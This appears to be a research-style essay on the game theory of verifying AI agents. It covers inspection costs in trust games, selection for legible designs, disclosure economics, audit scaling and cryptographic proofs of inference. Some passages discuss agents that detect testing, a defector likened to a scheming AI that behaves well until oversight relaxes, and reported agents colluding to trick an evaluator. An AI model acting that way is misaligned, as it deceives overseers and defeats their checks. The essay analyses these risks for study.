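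1. Let d be the probability of defection. Trusting without a check earns Alice 25(1 − d) − 100d on average, and inspecting earns her 25(1 − d) − c. She is willing to do either only if these are equal, which requires d = c/100.
2. Her average payoff is then 25(1 − c/100) − c = 25 − 1.25c. It reaches zero at c = 20, and above that price she refuses.
3. Bobble earns 25 from a cooperating agent whether or not Alice inspects. A defecting agent earns 150, but only if she trusts it without a check. Bobble is willing to do either only if she does so one time in six. She inspects the other five times.

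| Price of inspection | Chance of defection | Alice earns | Bobble earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 12 | 12% | 10 | 25 |
| 19 | 19% | 1.25 | 25 |
| Above 20 | No deal | 0 | 0 |

Alice inspects equally often at every positive price below 20. As the price falls within that range, the agent defects less, and Alice keeps the whole benefit. Bobble therefore gains a great deal by lowering the price from 21 to 19, but nothing by lowering it from 19 to 1. Kovařík and colleagues show that this pattern is general. Any game of this kind has finitely many prices at which behaviour changes abruptly. Between those prices, an equilibrium can continue with the inspector's strategy and the inspected party's earnings both unchanged.

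So in this game selection would remove agents that are too costly to inspect, but it would not favour the most legible of those that remain. Bobble may have one indirect reason to become more legible than that, because cheaper inspection makes another equilibrium harder to sustain. In that equilibrium, Alice refuses without checking because she expects the agent to defect. This makes sense only if she thinks defection is at least 72 per cent likely when the price of inspection is 7, or at least 96 per cent likely when it is 1.

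Sufficiently cheap inspection provably makes better outcomes possible for both sides whenever lack of trust in the inspected party is the only obstacle to cooperation. In other games, it can hurt both. In one example, two partners can earn 100 each from a joint business. One of them then protects the money with a four-letter password. If the other can cheaply simulate the first partner's choice of password, he can steal the money. The first partner foresees this and never joins the business, which leaves both worse off than if inspection were too expensive to use.

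The model also assumes that inspection is perfectly reliable and that only one side can inspect. It therefore leaves out fake source code and agents that recognise when they are being tested.

### When inspectors can choose their partners

Kovařík and colleagues give Alice only one possible partner. The calculation below, which is not from their paper, extends their game by adding a second.

Suppose Alice earns s from an agent that cooperates and still loses 100 to one that defects. The same reasoning gives a defection rate of c/100, so dealing with the agent is worth this much to her:

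s(1 − c/100) − c = s − c(1 + s/100)

She can choose between a simple agent, with s = 25 and c = 4, and an abler agent, with s = 30 and c = 12. The simple agent is worth 25 − 4 × 1.25 = 20 to her, and the abler agent is worth 30 − 12 × 1.3 = 14.4. She hires the simple agent, so its owner earns 25 and the abler agent's owner earns nothing. To be worth as much to her as the simple agent, the abler agent would need to bring her about 36.4 per deal, 45 per cent more than the simple agent does. Alternatively, its owner could cut the cost of inspecting it from 12 to about 7.7.

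A promise to defect less often would not help the abler agent. If Alice believed the promise, she would stop checking, and the agent's owner would then gain by breaking it.

The abler agent's owner could offer Alice a discount out of the 25 that the owner would otherwise keep. A discount of about 6.4 is enough to match the simple agent, but the simple agent's owner can offer a discount too. Even if the abler agent's owner gave up the whole 25, the simple agent's owner could match the offer and keep about 8. Competition on price therefore doesn't change who gets the contract, although it passes much of the benefit of legibility to Alice.

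A sufficiently capable agent can still make up for being hard to inspect. Near the simple agent's values, each extra unit of verification cost offsets about 1.3 units of gain.

The effect on a population can be worked out with the replicator equation. Suppose both designs earn their owners 25 per deal. If inspectors meet agents at random and hire whichever they meet, the two designs earn the same and neither spreads. Now let each inspector meet two agents at random and hire the one worth more to her. If the simple design has a share x of the population, at least one of the two candidates is simple with probability 1 − (1 − x)². With one deal per agent on average, each simple agent gets 2 − x deals and each abler agent gets 1 − x. Their earnings differ by 25 whatever x is, so

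dx/dt = 25x(1 − x).

The simple design takes over completely from any starting share above zero when there are at least two candidates to choose from, whereas with only one candidate there is no selection for legibility.

Inspectors do not lose from this change, since they earn 20 per deal with the simple design and 14.4 with the abler one. The lost capability matters in comparison with a world where checks are free, since the abler agent would then be worth 30 and would win. The outcome also depends on each inspector paying the full cost of inspection for every deal. If inspectors share findings, the cost per deal changes with the number of agents that use the same design.

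### Owners who help inspectors, and agents that randomise

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) note in a sequel, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, that the agent's owner may partly control the price of inspection. An owner who wants to be trusted might make the agent easier to understand or even subsidise the inspection, while an owner in conflict with the inspector might obscure the design. They doubt that a subsidy could bring the price to zero, because the inspector would be tempted to do a careless check and keep the rest of the money. Their formal model fixes the price, so it does not show how much an owner would spend.

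They mainly consider agents that act at random in ways an inspector cannot predict. Inspection then reveals only the probability that the agent will cooperate. The payoffs in their trust game are slightly different. Cooperation earns each side 20, while under defection Alice loses 100 and the owner, Bob, gains 100.

If Bob submits an agent that always cooperates, he could replace it with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, and Alice would still trust it after an inspection. He can keep lowering that rate to 83.3 per cent, where Alice's average payoff from trusting the agent is 20 × 5/6 − 100 × 1/6 = 0. At that point she cannot recover the cost of inspection, however low it is, so she has no reason to inspect, and the only equilibrium outcome is that she refuses the deal. The agent's conduct is completely legible to anyone who inspects it, but Bob uses Alice's reaction to work out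 how much cheating she will tolerate.

Alice does better if she can also trust the agent partially, for example by using a safer account that lowers each side's gain to 10 and her possible loss to 25. If an inspection shows that the agent cooperates less than about 88 per cent of the time, she prefers partial to full trust. This reduces Bob's earnings, so he has a reason not to let cooperation fall below 88 per cent. He usually submits an agent that cooperates at that rate and occasionally one that always defects. When inspection costs 2, he submits the defector about 8 per cent of the time, and both sides make a profit.

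Kovařík and colleagues also prove that this kind of inspection cannot make both sides better off if the agent sees the inspector's move before acting. Hidden randomness can protect privacy. In the password example, the partner could choose the password at random, so an inspection would show how the password was generated without revealing it.

### Checking less as trust grows

In all these games the parties deal only once. When the same two parties deal repeatedly, they can reduce the cost of checking by checking less often. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) models this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A check reveals whether the partner cooperated in the last round, for example whether a shop charged the right amount. This is monitoring rather than reading the partner's code, so it does not predict what an unfamiliar agent will do.

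The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, so it must check every round. The researchers compare it with a trust-based cooperator that starts in the same way but checks less once the partner has cooperated often enough. In their standard settings, trust begins when the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three. The strategy then cooperates every round and checks with probability one in four. If it discovers a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently.

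Each player earns 1 per round of mutual cooperation and loses 0.25 per check, and a relationship lasts 50 rounds on average. Two trust-based cooperators each make about 15 checks in 50 rounds, so each earns about 0.93 per round. Two tit-for-tat players check every round, so each earns 0.75 per round.

The researchers simulate a population of 100 in which players tend to copy those who earn more and occasionally try something new. They include players who always cooperate and players who always defect, along with a trust-based defector that cooperates until it has earned trust and defects from then on. They measure how much of the time each strategy makes up the population:

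- When checks are free, tit-for-tat and the trust-based cooperator both do well.
- As the cost rises, tit-for-tat declines quickly. The trust-based cooperator is the most common strategy up to a cost of about 0.3.
- When checks are very expensive, unconditional defectors are the most common. Even then, having the trust-based strategies available raises the overall level of cooperation.

The trust-based defector is the main threat to trusting players. If they check one round in four, it defects about four times before its partner notices. By the paper's payoff formula, it then averages about 0.2 per round over the relationship, compared with the 0.93 that trusting players earn with each other. If they check only one round in fifty, it earns about 1.27 and they earn about 0.98, so exploiting trust gives the higher payoff. The best checking rate is therefore between these two. When checks reduce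 payoffs only slightly but trusting players rarely make them, the option to trust can even reduce cooperation.

High stakes and short relationships also favour the trust-based defector. It is by far the most common strategy when Han and colleagues shorten the relationship to 20 rounds and multiply the game's payoffs by 1,000. One betrayal then gains more than cooperating for the few remaining rounds would. The model puts trusting players at a disadvantage by assuming that the defector always knows exactly when its partner will start to trust it.

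*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to games with a weaker temptation to defect and to players who sometimes make mistakes. The trust-based cooperator remains common, but it raises cooperation mainly where the temptation is strong or mistakes occur. A single accidental defection sets off retaliation between two tit-for-tat players, but a trusting player doesn't notice mistakes in rounds it doesn't check. The paper compares the trust-based defector to a scheming AI system, which behaves well until its developers relax their oversight and then pursues other goals.

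This kind of trust should weaken selection for legibility. If the cost of a check doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, a tit-for-tat player loses another 0.25 per round, while a trusting player loses only about 0.07 more. An agent that is hard to check is therefore at less of a disadvantage with partners who already trust it than with strangers. In a market where agents mostly meet new partners, or where owners replace their agents every few months, an agent has less time to build a good record that makes up for being hard to check.

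### Could legibility itself evolve?

In the published models above, either every agent is equally costly to check or the cost depends on who is checking. None includes designs that differ in legibility and pass this difference on to their copies. Perret and colleagues suggest letting agents differ in how easily they monitor others in future work, but this would again be a difference between inspectors. They also keep the trust threshold and the checking rate fixed, but propose letting both evolve.

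More recent work has not filled this gap. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026) uses an evolutionary game with deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators. When an investigator checks a truth-teller, the check lowers only the investigator's payoff. All truth-tellers are alike, so selection cannot favour those whose honesty is easier to confirm. Duclaux and colleagues observe that the literature treats transparency as a fixed feature of the environment. To prevent collusion, they instead let a designer choose how much agents can learn about each other, so transparency does not evolve in their model either.

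The closest approach is *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), in which each player's strategy is a short document in ordinary language. One player, the dictator, reads the other's document and then either splits a sum of money equally or keeps it all. A language model interprets the documents and decides what each dictator would do. Glass calls a strategy legible if such readers classify it according to how it actually behaves, and he connects legibility directly to the strategy's score. The dictator has 60 units to divide, and each additional unit adds less utility, so receiving a share is worth about five times what the dictator gives up by sharing. A cooperative strategy that one dictator misreads as selfish therefore loses about as much as it would by sharing with five others.

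Reading is free in this game, but players can misread a document, and the player whose document is hard to interpret bears most of the loss. In the trust game, by contrast, the inspector pays for an inspection that is always accurate. Legibility can therefore benefit an agent even without partner choice, if inspectors make mistakes about agents that are hard to read. Glass's main tournament doesn't isolate this benefit, because its nine documents all follow different rules. Isolating it would require pairs of documents that prescribe the same behaviour but differ in how clearly they describe it.

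## Whether ease of verification goes with good values

When clients can choose between two candidates, simple designs take over because they are easier to check. Whether the population improves or worsens depends on how the simple designs behave compared with the designs they displace. The Price equation, which George Price developed in evolutionary biology, gives the exact relationship.

### The Price equation

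Give each agent a goodness score g, and let w be its fitness, meaning the number of copies it leaves in the next round. Agents that leave more copies count for more in the next round's average, so that average is E(wg)/w̄, where E and the bar both stand for an average over the current population. Subtracting the current average ḡ gives the change:

Δḡ = E(wg)/w̄ − ḡ = Cov(w, g)/w̄

The change in mean goodness equals the covariance of fitness and goodness, divided by mean fitness. The covariance is positive if better agents tend to leave more copies and negative if they tend to leave fewer. This equation assumes that copies are exact. If copies differ from their originals by Δg, the equation gains a second term, E(wΔg)/w̄.

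Now suppose that fitness depends only on legibility. Let ℓ be an agent's legibility score, and let w = a + bℓ, with b positive. Then

Δḡ = bρσ_ℓσ_g/w̄

where ρ is the correlation between legibility and goodness, and σ_ℓ and σ_g measure how widely the two traits vary. For a given amount of variation and a given advantage b, mean goodness moves in proportion to the correlation.

In a hypothetical population of 100 agents, 50 are legible and 50 are opaque (hard to check). Each legible agent leaves three copies and each opaque agent leaves one. Half of all the agents are good and score 1, and the rest score 0, so mean goodness starts at 0.5.

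| Correlation | Good agents among the 50 legible | Good agents among the 50 opaque | Mean goodness after one round | Mean goodness in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.6 | 10 | 40 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

In the first row, E(wg) is 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.3. Subtracting w̄ḡ = 2 × 0.5 = 1 leaves a covariance of 0.3, and dividing by the mean fitness of 2 gives a rise of 0.15. Goodness stops changing once only legible agents remain, because legibility no longer varies. The population's average goodness then equals the average among the legible designs at the start.

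The arguments about whether ease of verification correlates positively or negatively with good values come mostly from economic models of sellers and workers. None of them includes a measurement of this correlation among AI agents.

### Agents with nothing to hide

The case for a positive correlation starts with an example from Grossman (1981). *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* describes a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie, but may be vague. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Economists call this unraveling, because each seller who discloses makes buyers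 think worse of those who stay silent.

Grossman proves the result for a single seller whose customers will never return, so it does not depend on competition or reputation. That makes it relevant to agents that deal mostly with strangers. If the owner of an honest agent can show that it is honest, clients will suspect any agent whose owner shows nothing.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who may hide data about a product but cannot falsify it. The proof is short:

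1. The salesman could always report everything. Whatever the truth is, the report he chooses must therefore make the product look at least as good as the full truth would.
2. Rational buyers are right on average, so his reports cannot make products look better than they are on average.
3. Both can hold only if every report gives buyers the same estimate of quality as the full truth. He hides nothing that matters to them.

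These results hold only if statements are true and take almost no time or money to communicate and check. Grossman's example of a claim that fails this condition is a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which a patient might need four years of medical training to understand. Milgrom adds that buyers must be able to detect any withheld information, which in effect means verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know".

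For AI agents, the most doubtful condition is cheap verification. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, let the cost of disclosure differ between sellers and assume that only the seller knows it. A seller whose product is worth x and whose disclosure cost is c discloses if x − c is at least P, the price buyers pay when a seller stays silent. Buyers set that price at the average worth of the products whose sellers stay silent:

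P = E(x | x < P + c)

An example, which is not from their paper, shows how this affects opaque agents. Suppose an agent's value to a client is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, whatever its design. Verification costs the owner 5 for the half of designs that are legible and 35 for the half that are opaque, and clients cannot tell which kind a silent owner has. The equation then gives P = 25. Owners of legible agents disclose if the agent is worth at least 30, but owners of opaque agents disclose only if it is worth at least 60. An opaque agent worth 55 therefore sells for 25, while a legible agent worth 55 brings its owner 50 after the cost of verification.

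In this example, silence is evidence of low worth, since the average silent agent is worth 25 and the average agent is worth 50. Worth is therefore correlated with having been verified, but the example assumes it is uncorrelated with ease of verification. Legible designs still earn 49.5 on average, against 33 for opaque ones, so selection would favour legible designs even though they start out no better.

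Some owners may be unable to show anything, as with a neural network that nobody knows how to analyse. Bertomeu and colleagues treat this as an infinite cost. If half the designs in the example are of this kind and the rest cost nothing to verify, clients pay about 41 for a silent agent. If only a tenth are unverifiable, clients pay about 24, because most silent owners are now hiding a poor agent. The unverifiable agents are worth 50 on average in both cases, so their owners are paid less as legible designs spread, regardless of how good the agents are.

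Bertomeu and colleagues find that full disclosure can occur despite moderate costs when very bad outcomes are common enough, because silence then looks so bad that owners pay to avoid it. Owners of AI agents could be in this position if clients fear that an agent might empty their accounts. The researchers also fitted their model to company managers' earnings forecasts and estimated a disclosure cost that is high on average and varies widely between firms. If disclosure costs vary similarly between owners of AI agents, an owner's silence will be a poor guide to what the agent is like.

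Full disclosure can also fail because a good agent has no statement available that would distinguish it from a bad one. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that the classical result breaks down in such cases, but gives conditions under which it returns if the sender had to acquire the information first. A trustworthy agent has no such statement when a treacherous agent looks the same to inspectors, as in the undetectable deviations described earlier. When buyers can absorb only k of N facts, Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which the seller reports the k most favourable. An inspector with time to read only ten proofs about an agent should therefore expect its owner to have picked the ten most favourable.

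Another reason to expect a positive correlation is that agents behave better when checks take little effort, as in the trust game. Kovařík and colleagues explain that when the inspector checks some of the time, the information from a check must be worth exactly the effort of getting it, so easier checks allow less cheating.

This good conduct does not amount to good values. The owner in the trust game tells the agent to cooperate because Alice might check. If checking became difficult again, the owner would have the agent cheat more often.

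### Conduct outside the deal

Clients ask about what affects them. The purchasing agent that hired a contractor to move customer records wanted to know whether the contractor would copy them. It had no comparable reason to ask whether the contractor would help conceal a data breach from the customers. Every contractor could end up disclosing whether it copies records without anyone asking whether it would help conceal a breach.

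Suppose that an agent's conduct towards its partners is independent of its conduct towards outsiders, and that its earnings depend only on the first. Earnings are then uncorrelated with conduct towards outsiders, so selection leaves that conduct unchanged, apart from random drift. More rigorous checks would not change this, because they would only sort agents more accurately by the trait that clients care about.

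Honesty toward clients and honesty toward outsiders may not be independent, however. If an agent is honest with its clients because it is honest with everyone, selecting for the first trait would also select for the second. How often this happens depends on how developers make agents honest. Training agents to be honest in general should link the two traits more closely than giving them a rule that applies only to paying clients.

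Inspectors can also check how an agent treats others. TitForTatBot, in the library that Duclaux and colleagues tested, does to its opponent what the opponent would do to CooperateBot. It therefore refuses to cooperate with a program that deals fairly with its equals but exploits the defenceless. If that program cooperates only with programs that it can prove will cooperate, TitForTatBot gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have got by cooperating. DupocBot checks only how the opponent will treat DupocBot, so it cooperates and gets the 2. Clients have a clear motive to check how an agent treats outsiders only if they might later be outsiders themselves, or if a regulator or an insurer requires it.

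### Simple aims and measured tasks

A negative correlation would arise if good values were harder to verify than bad or indifferent ones. For example, one agent might follow a rule never to pass on a client's records, while a more conscientious agent might keep them confidential unless the client consents, a court orders their release or someone's life is in danger. An inspector has to establish one property to verify the first agent, but for the second must also establish that it recognises each exception and handles combinations of them correctly. If n yes-or-no circumstances can each affect what the agent should do, there are 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 for ten circumstances and just over a million for twenty.

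That count is a worst case, since one proof can cover many combinations. An inspector may also need only a narrow guarantee, such as a proof that the agent cannot send records outside the client's network. A subtle agent can meet that requirement as well as a crude one. Simple agents are also not always legible, as CupodBot illustrates.

Deception can also require complexity. An agent that behaves well under inspection and badly elsewhere has to recognise inspections and keep two patterns of behaviour, so a decent agent may be simpler. The argument for a negative correlation is therefore most convincing when agents with good but complicated values compete against legible agents with crude aims, and least convincing when they compete against deceivers.

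The people who build agents can also create a negative correlation. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills the tests covered.

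In the two-task version of their model, the agent chooses effort t₁ on basic skills and t₂ on higher-order thinking, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The employer gains B(t₁, t₂) but sees only x = t₁ + ε, a noisy measure of the first task. The employer pays a flat wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of x. The best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

Here B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast each task becomes harder as effort on it rises. Similarly, C₁₂ is how fast one task becomes harder as effort on the other rises. The agent's aversion to risk is r, and σ² is the variance of the noise.

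To illustrate the formula, again with made-up numbers, suppose the measure has no noise, C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1, and C₁₂ = ½. Suppose also that the agent will put 10 units of effort into each task for a flat wage, and that each unit on either task is worth 3 to the employer.

- With a bonus of 3, the full value of the measured task, effort goes to 14 on that task and 8 on the other. The employer's extra benefit is 6, and the agent's extra cost is also 6, so the two together gain nothing.
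- The best bonus is 3 − 3 × ½ = 1.5. Effort is then 12 and 9, for a joint gain of 1.5.
- If the unmeasured task is worth 6 per unit, the best bonus is zero, and any reward for the measured task does net harm.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of home repairs, a homeowner can easily measure whether a contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without these unmeasured qualities, and the contractor can shift effort freely between tasks, any bonus for punctuality draws all effort away from them. A flat fee is then best, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

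Developers of AI agents can likewise work on conduct that clients verify and reward, or on an agent's judgement in situations that no client will examine. If the two compete for the same engineers and training time, rewarding the first takes resources from the second. Any resulting loss of goodness between an agent and its copies belongs to the second term of the Price equation. Suppose that in the first row of the table above, the copies of legible agents average 0.1 less goodness than their originals. The second term is then 0.5 × 3 × (−0.1)/2 = −0.075, which cancels half of the 0.15 that selection adds.

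The model also supports two objections to this argument. If C₁₂ is negative, work on one task makes the other easier. With C₁₂ = −½ in the example, a bonus of 3 raises effort on the measured task to 14 and on the unmeasured task to 12. Making an AI agent legible could have this effect if it exposes faults that developers would otherwise have missed. The agent in the model also makes some effort without a bonus, and developers may likewise care about outsiders even if clients don't pay them to.

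Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that, to protect unmeasured work, employers should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. In the same way, a client might let a simple, verified program handle payments while a more capable but opaque agent only gives advice. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes how his work moved towards firms that rely heavily on instruments other than pay, which include restrictions. His paper with Milgrom finds that an employer should limit outside activities most severely when performance inside the firm is hard to measure. A client who cannot verify an agent's values could similarly restrict what it can access.

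These remedies suit an employer better than a market. An employer weakens the bonus for the measured task because neglect of the unmeasured task reduces its own profit. A client who hires an agent for one deal loses nothing if the developer has neglected how the agent treats outsiders, so the client has no reason to reward legibility less.

### A good agent that is expensive to check

The trust game can show how a good agent loses business, although this example is not from the paper by Kovařík and colleagues. Alice gains 25 from an agent that cooperates and loses 100 to one that defects. One candidate always cooperates, but Alice does not know this, and a check that would establish it costs 25. She assigns probability p to the candidate always cooperating and 1 − p to it always defecting.

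Checking it is never worthwhile, because inspection would use up everything she could gain. Trusting it without checking is worth 25p − 100(1 − p) = 125p − 100 to her, which is positive only if p is above 0.8. If she could instead hire the simple agent of the previous section, which was worth 20 to her net of inspection, trusting this one would be better only if 125p − 100 were more than 20, which requires p to be above 0.96.

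Suppose Alice is 90 per cent confident in the opaque agent. She would trust it if there were no simple agent, for an average gain of 12.5. When the simple agent is available, she hires that one, although the opaque agent would have given her 25 with no risk. If checking were cheaper, she could examine the opaque agent first and hire the simple one only if the opaque agent failed. But finding that the opaque agent is good would gain her at most 5 more than hiring the simple one, so the check would have to cost less than 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

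The opaque agent's goodness makes no difference to this outcome. Alice would be equally confident in an agent that always defected and was just as hard to check, so that agent would lose the contract too. Among opaque agents that nobody hires, fitness does not vary with goodness, so selection removes good and bad agents at the same rate. The good agent also gets no chance to build the record that might raise Alice's confidence from 0.9 to 0.96.

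The owner of an opaque agent could offer a warranty. Grossman shows that when buyers cannot verify quality but can observe a breakdown, a full warranty can replace disclosure, and risk-averse buyers treat anything less as a sign that the seller is trying to mislead them. In the trust game, an owner gains 150 if the agent defects and 25 if it cooperates. Promising to pay Alice more than 125 after a defection would therefore make defection less profitable for the owner than cooperation, and would leave Alice with more than the 25 she gets from cooperation. She could then hire the agent without checking it, and if the agent is reliably good, the promise would cost its owner nothing.

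The warranty works only if Alice can detect the defection, a third party can confirm it and the owner can afford to pay. When these conditions hold, legibility no longer determines who gets the contract. But the warranty does not give good agents an advantage over bad ones, because an unscrupulous owner can offer the same warranty and instruct the agent to keep to the deal. It also does not protect people outside the deal.

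### Cooperation at outsiders' expense

Two agents that can verify each other may use this ability to harm others. Suppose two sellers delegate their pricing to agents. Each agent could undercut the other, but if each can prove that the other will keep its prices high, both sellers earn more at their customers' expense. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, mutual cooperation brings the two players 4 units in total. If it costs customers 6, the combined result is a loss of 2, but the agents still get higher payoffs by being legible to each other.

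The collusion that Duclaux and colleagues model has the same structure. It could arise in debate, a training method in which AI systems challenge each other's claims. If each agent is tempted to report the other, reporting is defection and staying silent together is cooperation. In the researchers' experiments, greater transparency increases cooperation, which in this setting means more collusion.

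They also point to incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reports described agents working together to trick an evaluator, and some agents ending their own runs to get information for others. This is evidence that agents can cooperate against the people who run them, but not that they did so by verifying each other's code.

Harm to outsiders can also pay directly, which adds another force to the Price equation. Let fitness be w = a + bℓ + dg, where d is what goodness itself adds to fitness. Then

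Δḡ = [b Cov(ℓ, g) + d Var(g)]/w̄

If mistreating outsiders helps agents leave more copies, d is negative. In the table's zero-correlation row, if agents without goodness leave 0.4 extra copies each, mean fitness rises to 2.2 and mean goodness falls from 0.5 to about 0.45 in one round. A positive correlation between legibility and goodness would then raise mean goodness only if its effect outweighed this one.

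The outcome depends on who can inspect the agents. If customers or regulators can read the same code that the pricing agents read, a rule to keep prices high is also evidence against the sellers. Agents that reveal their code only to each other can collude without that risk. Designers could limit what agents can learn about each other, as Duclaux and colleagues propose, and still give an overseer full access to each agent. But this limit would make it harder for the agents to verify partners in deals that harm nobody.

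## How verification costs grow with the population

The trust game accounts for the resources needed to inspect one agent once, and a larger population needs more inspections. If 10,000 agents each inspect all the others, that takes 10,000 × 9,999 = 99,990,000 inspections. If each agent runs one of ten designs, ten audits, one per design, can replace those inspections, as long as the agents share the results and can confirm with little effort which design a partner is running.

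Let N be the number of agents and D the number of designs. Let A be the price of auditing how one design behaves, and i the price of one identity check. The total costs are:

- N(N − 1)A if every agent audits every other
- DA + N(N − 1)i if the agents share one audit per design and otherwise check only identity

Both totals grow roughly with the square of the population, but in the second total only the cost of identity checks grows that fast. The table uses made-up prices of $1 million per audit and a tenth of a cent per identity check.

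| Arrangement | Audits | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent audits every other | 99,990,000 | $99.99 trillion |
| Agents share audits, and each has its own design | 10,000 | $10 billion |
| Agents share audits, and there are ten designs | 10 | $10.1 million |

Sharing audit results cuts the total verification work by a factor of about 10,000, and moving to ten designs cuts it by a further factor of about 1,000. A population in which every agent has a different design could therefore avoid most of the wasted work if its members trusted each other's audits.

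Sharing results works when a question has the same answer for everyone, such as whether a contractor copies customer records. In a program game, the answer depends on which program the other player is. A proof that some program will cooperate with FairBot doesn't show how it will treat PrudentBot. Among 10,000 different programs, sharing therefore saves no work, because each of the 99,990,000 questions is different. A population built from ten designs raises only 100 questions, one for how each design treats each of the ten, including its own copies.

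### How a common design becomes cheaper

When an audit that costs A dollars is shared among n copies of an agent, the cost per copy is A/n. A 1 million dollar audit therefore costs 1,000 dollars per copy for 1,000 copies, compared with the full million for a unique agent. Economists call this increasing returns, because a design becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market in which technologies improve as they gain users, and finds that chance events can lock the market into one technology, which may not be the most efficient. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, Alfred Marshall guessed in 1890 that such a market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start". An AI agent design could get that start when one large buyer picks it because the buyer already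 has a contract with the developer. The design's lead then grows because the next buyer can share the cost of its audit.

Now suppose a better design appears when the first has 1,000 owners, who have already paid for its audit. The new design would bring each owner 5,000 dollars more, but it needs its own audit. An owner who switched alone would lose 995,000 dollars. At least 200 owners would have to switch together to break even, and if all 1,000 did so, each would gain 4,000 dollars. Each owner does best to let others switch first, so they may all keep the first design. Arthur adds that expectations about others' choices can make lock-in worse, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo it.

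A developer with enough money could break the deadlock by paying for the audit in advance and recovering the cost from later customers. This would help new designs from large developers more than those from small ones. Frequent updates would also weaken the old design's advantage if each new version needed a fresh audit, because its owners would have to keep paying too.

The saving from sharing an audit also shrinks as a design becomes more common. If auditing a design costs $1 million, the owners of ten designs with 1,000 copies each pay $1,000 per copy. If they all moved to a single design, they would pay $100 per copy, but an owner whose own design was worth $5,000 more to them would not switch to save $900. Shared audits therefore push out rare designs but don't necessarily leave only one.

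Suppose an audit costs A and a specialised design is worth δ more to each of its users than the common alternative. The added value covers the cost of the audit once the design has A/δ users, so a population of N agents can support at most Nδ/A such designs. If an audit costs 1 million dollars and δ is 5,000 dollars, each design needs 200 users, and 10,000 agents can support at most 50 designs. If the population grew to 100,000 and the cost of an audit stayed the same, the limit would rise to 500. Growth can therefore make a population more diverse, but this is less likely where an agent's conduct depends on its partner, because a new design then needs a separate analysis for every design already in use.

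### What it costs to prove identity

The identity checks that need the fewest resources use attestation, which relies on confidential computing. A chip encrypts a running program's memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. At start-up, the hardware signs a measurement of the software with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with and without this protection. It slowed a model with 229 billion parameters by about 1.5 per cent on four chips and about 3 per cent on eight. Standard software not adjusted for confidential computing ran 30 to 40 per cent slower, and training ran 10 to 13 per cent slower. On an older generation of chips, Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a slowdown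 of 4 to 8 per cent. Most of the slowdown comes from encryption. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that its system, which adds attestation to a machine already in confidential mode, did not slow the model any further.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, did not measure how long attestation takes at start-up or test whether the protection resists attack. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that an inspector has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware. The method also works only on certain chips, and the signature covers only what the machine loaded at the start, not anything the agent reads or remembers later.

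Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. With each reply, it supplies a proof that a model with those weights produces that output from that prompt. A zero-knowledge version of the proof reveals nothing about the weights. Until recently, these proofs were far too slow to use. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 7 billion parameters.

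Two systems from 2026 are much faster. Sable needs about 0.02 seconds per token for a model with 32 billion parameters (Solberg, *Sable*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports measurements of FlashProve, a prototype by Anthropic and academic and industry partners.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 32 billion parameters | 400 billion, about 17 billion of them active per token |
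| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Computing time compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 72 to 94 times |
| Size of one proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check one proof | 19 seconds | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

The two ratios use different baselines, so they do not show which system is more efficient. Solberg puts the cost of a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. FlashProve also needs a commitment that takes 39 minutes to prepare and then serves about 16 million requests. This gives a small increasing return to scale, because the preparation is spread over more requests. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. Its proof of a coding assistant's full run took about 100 seconds to produce and 0.28 seconds to check.

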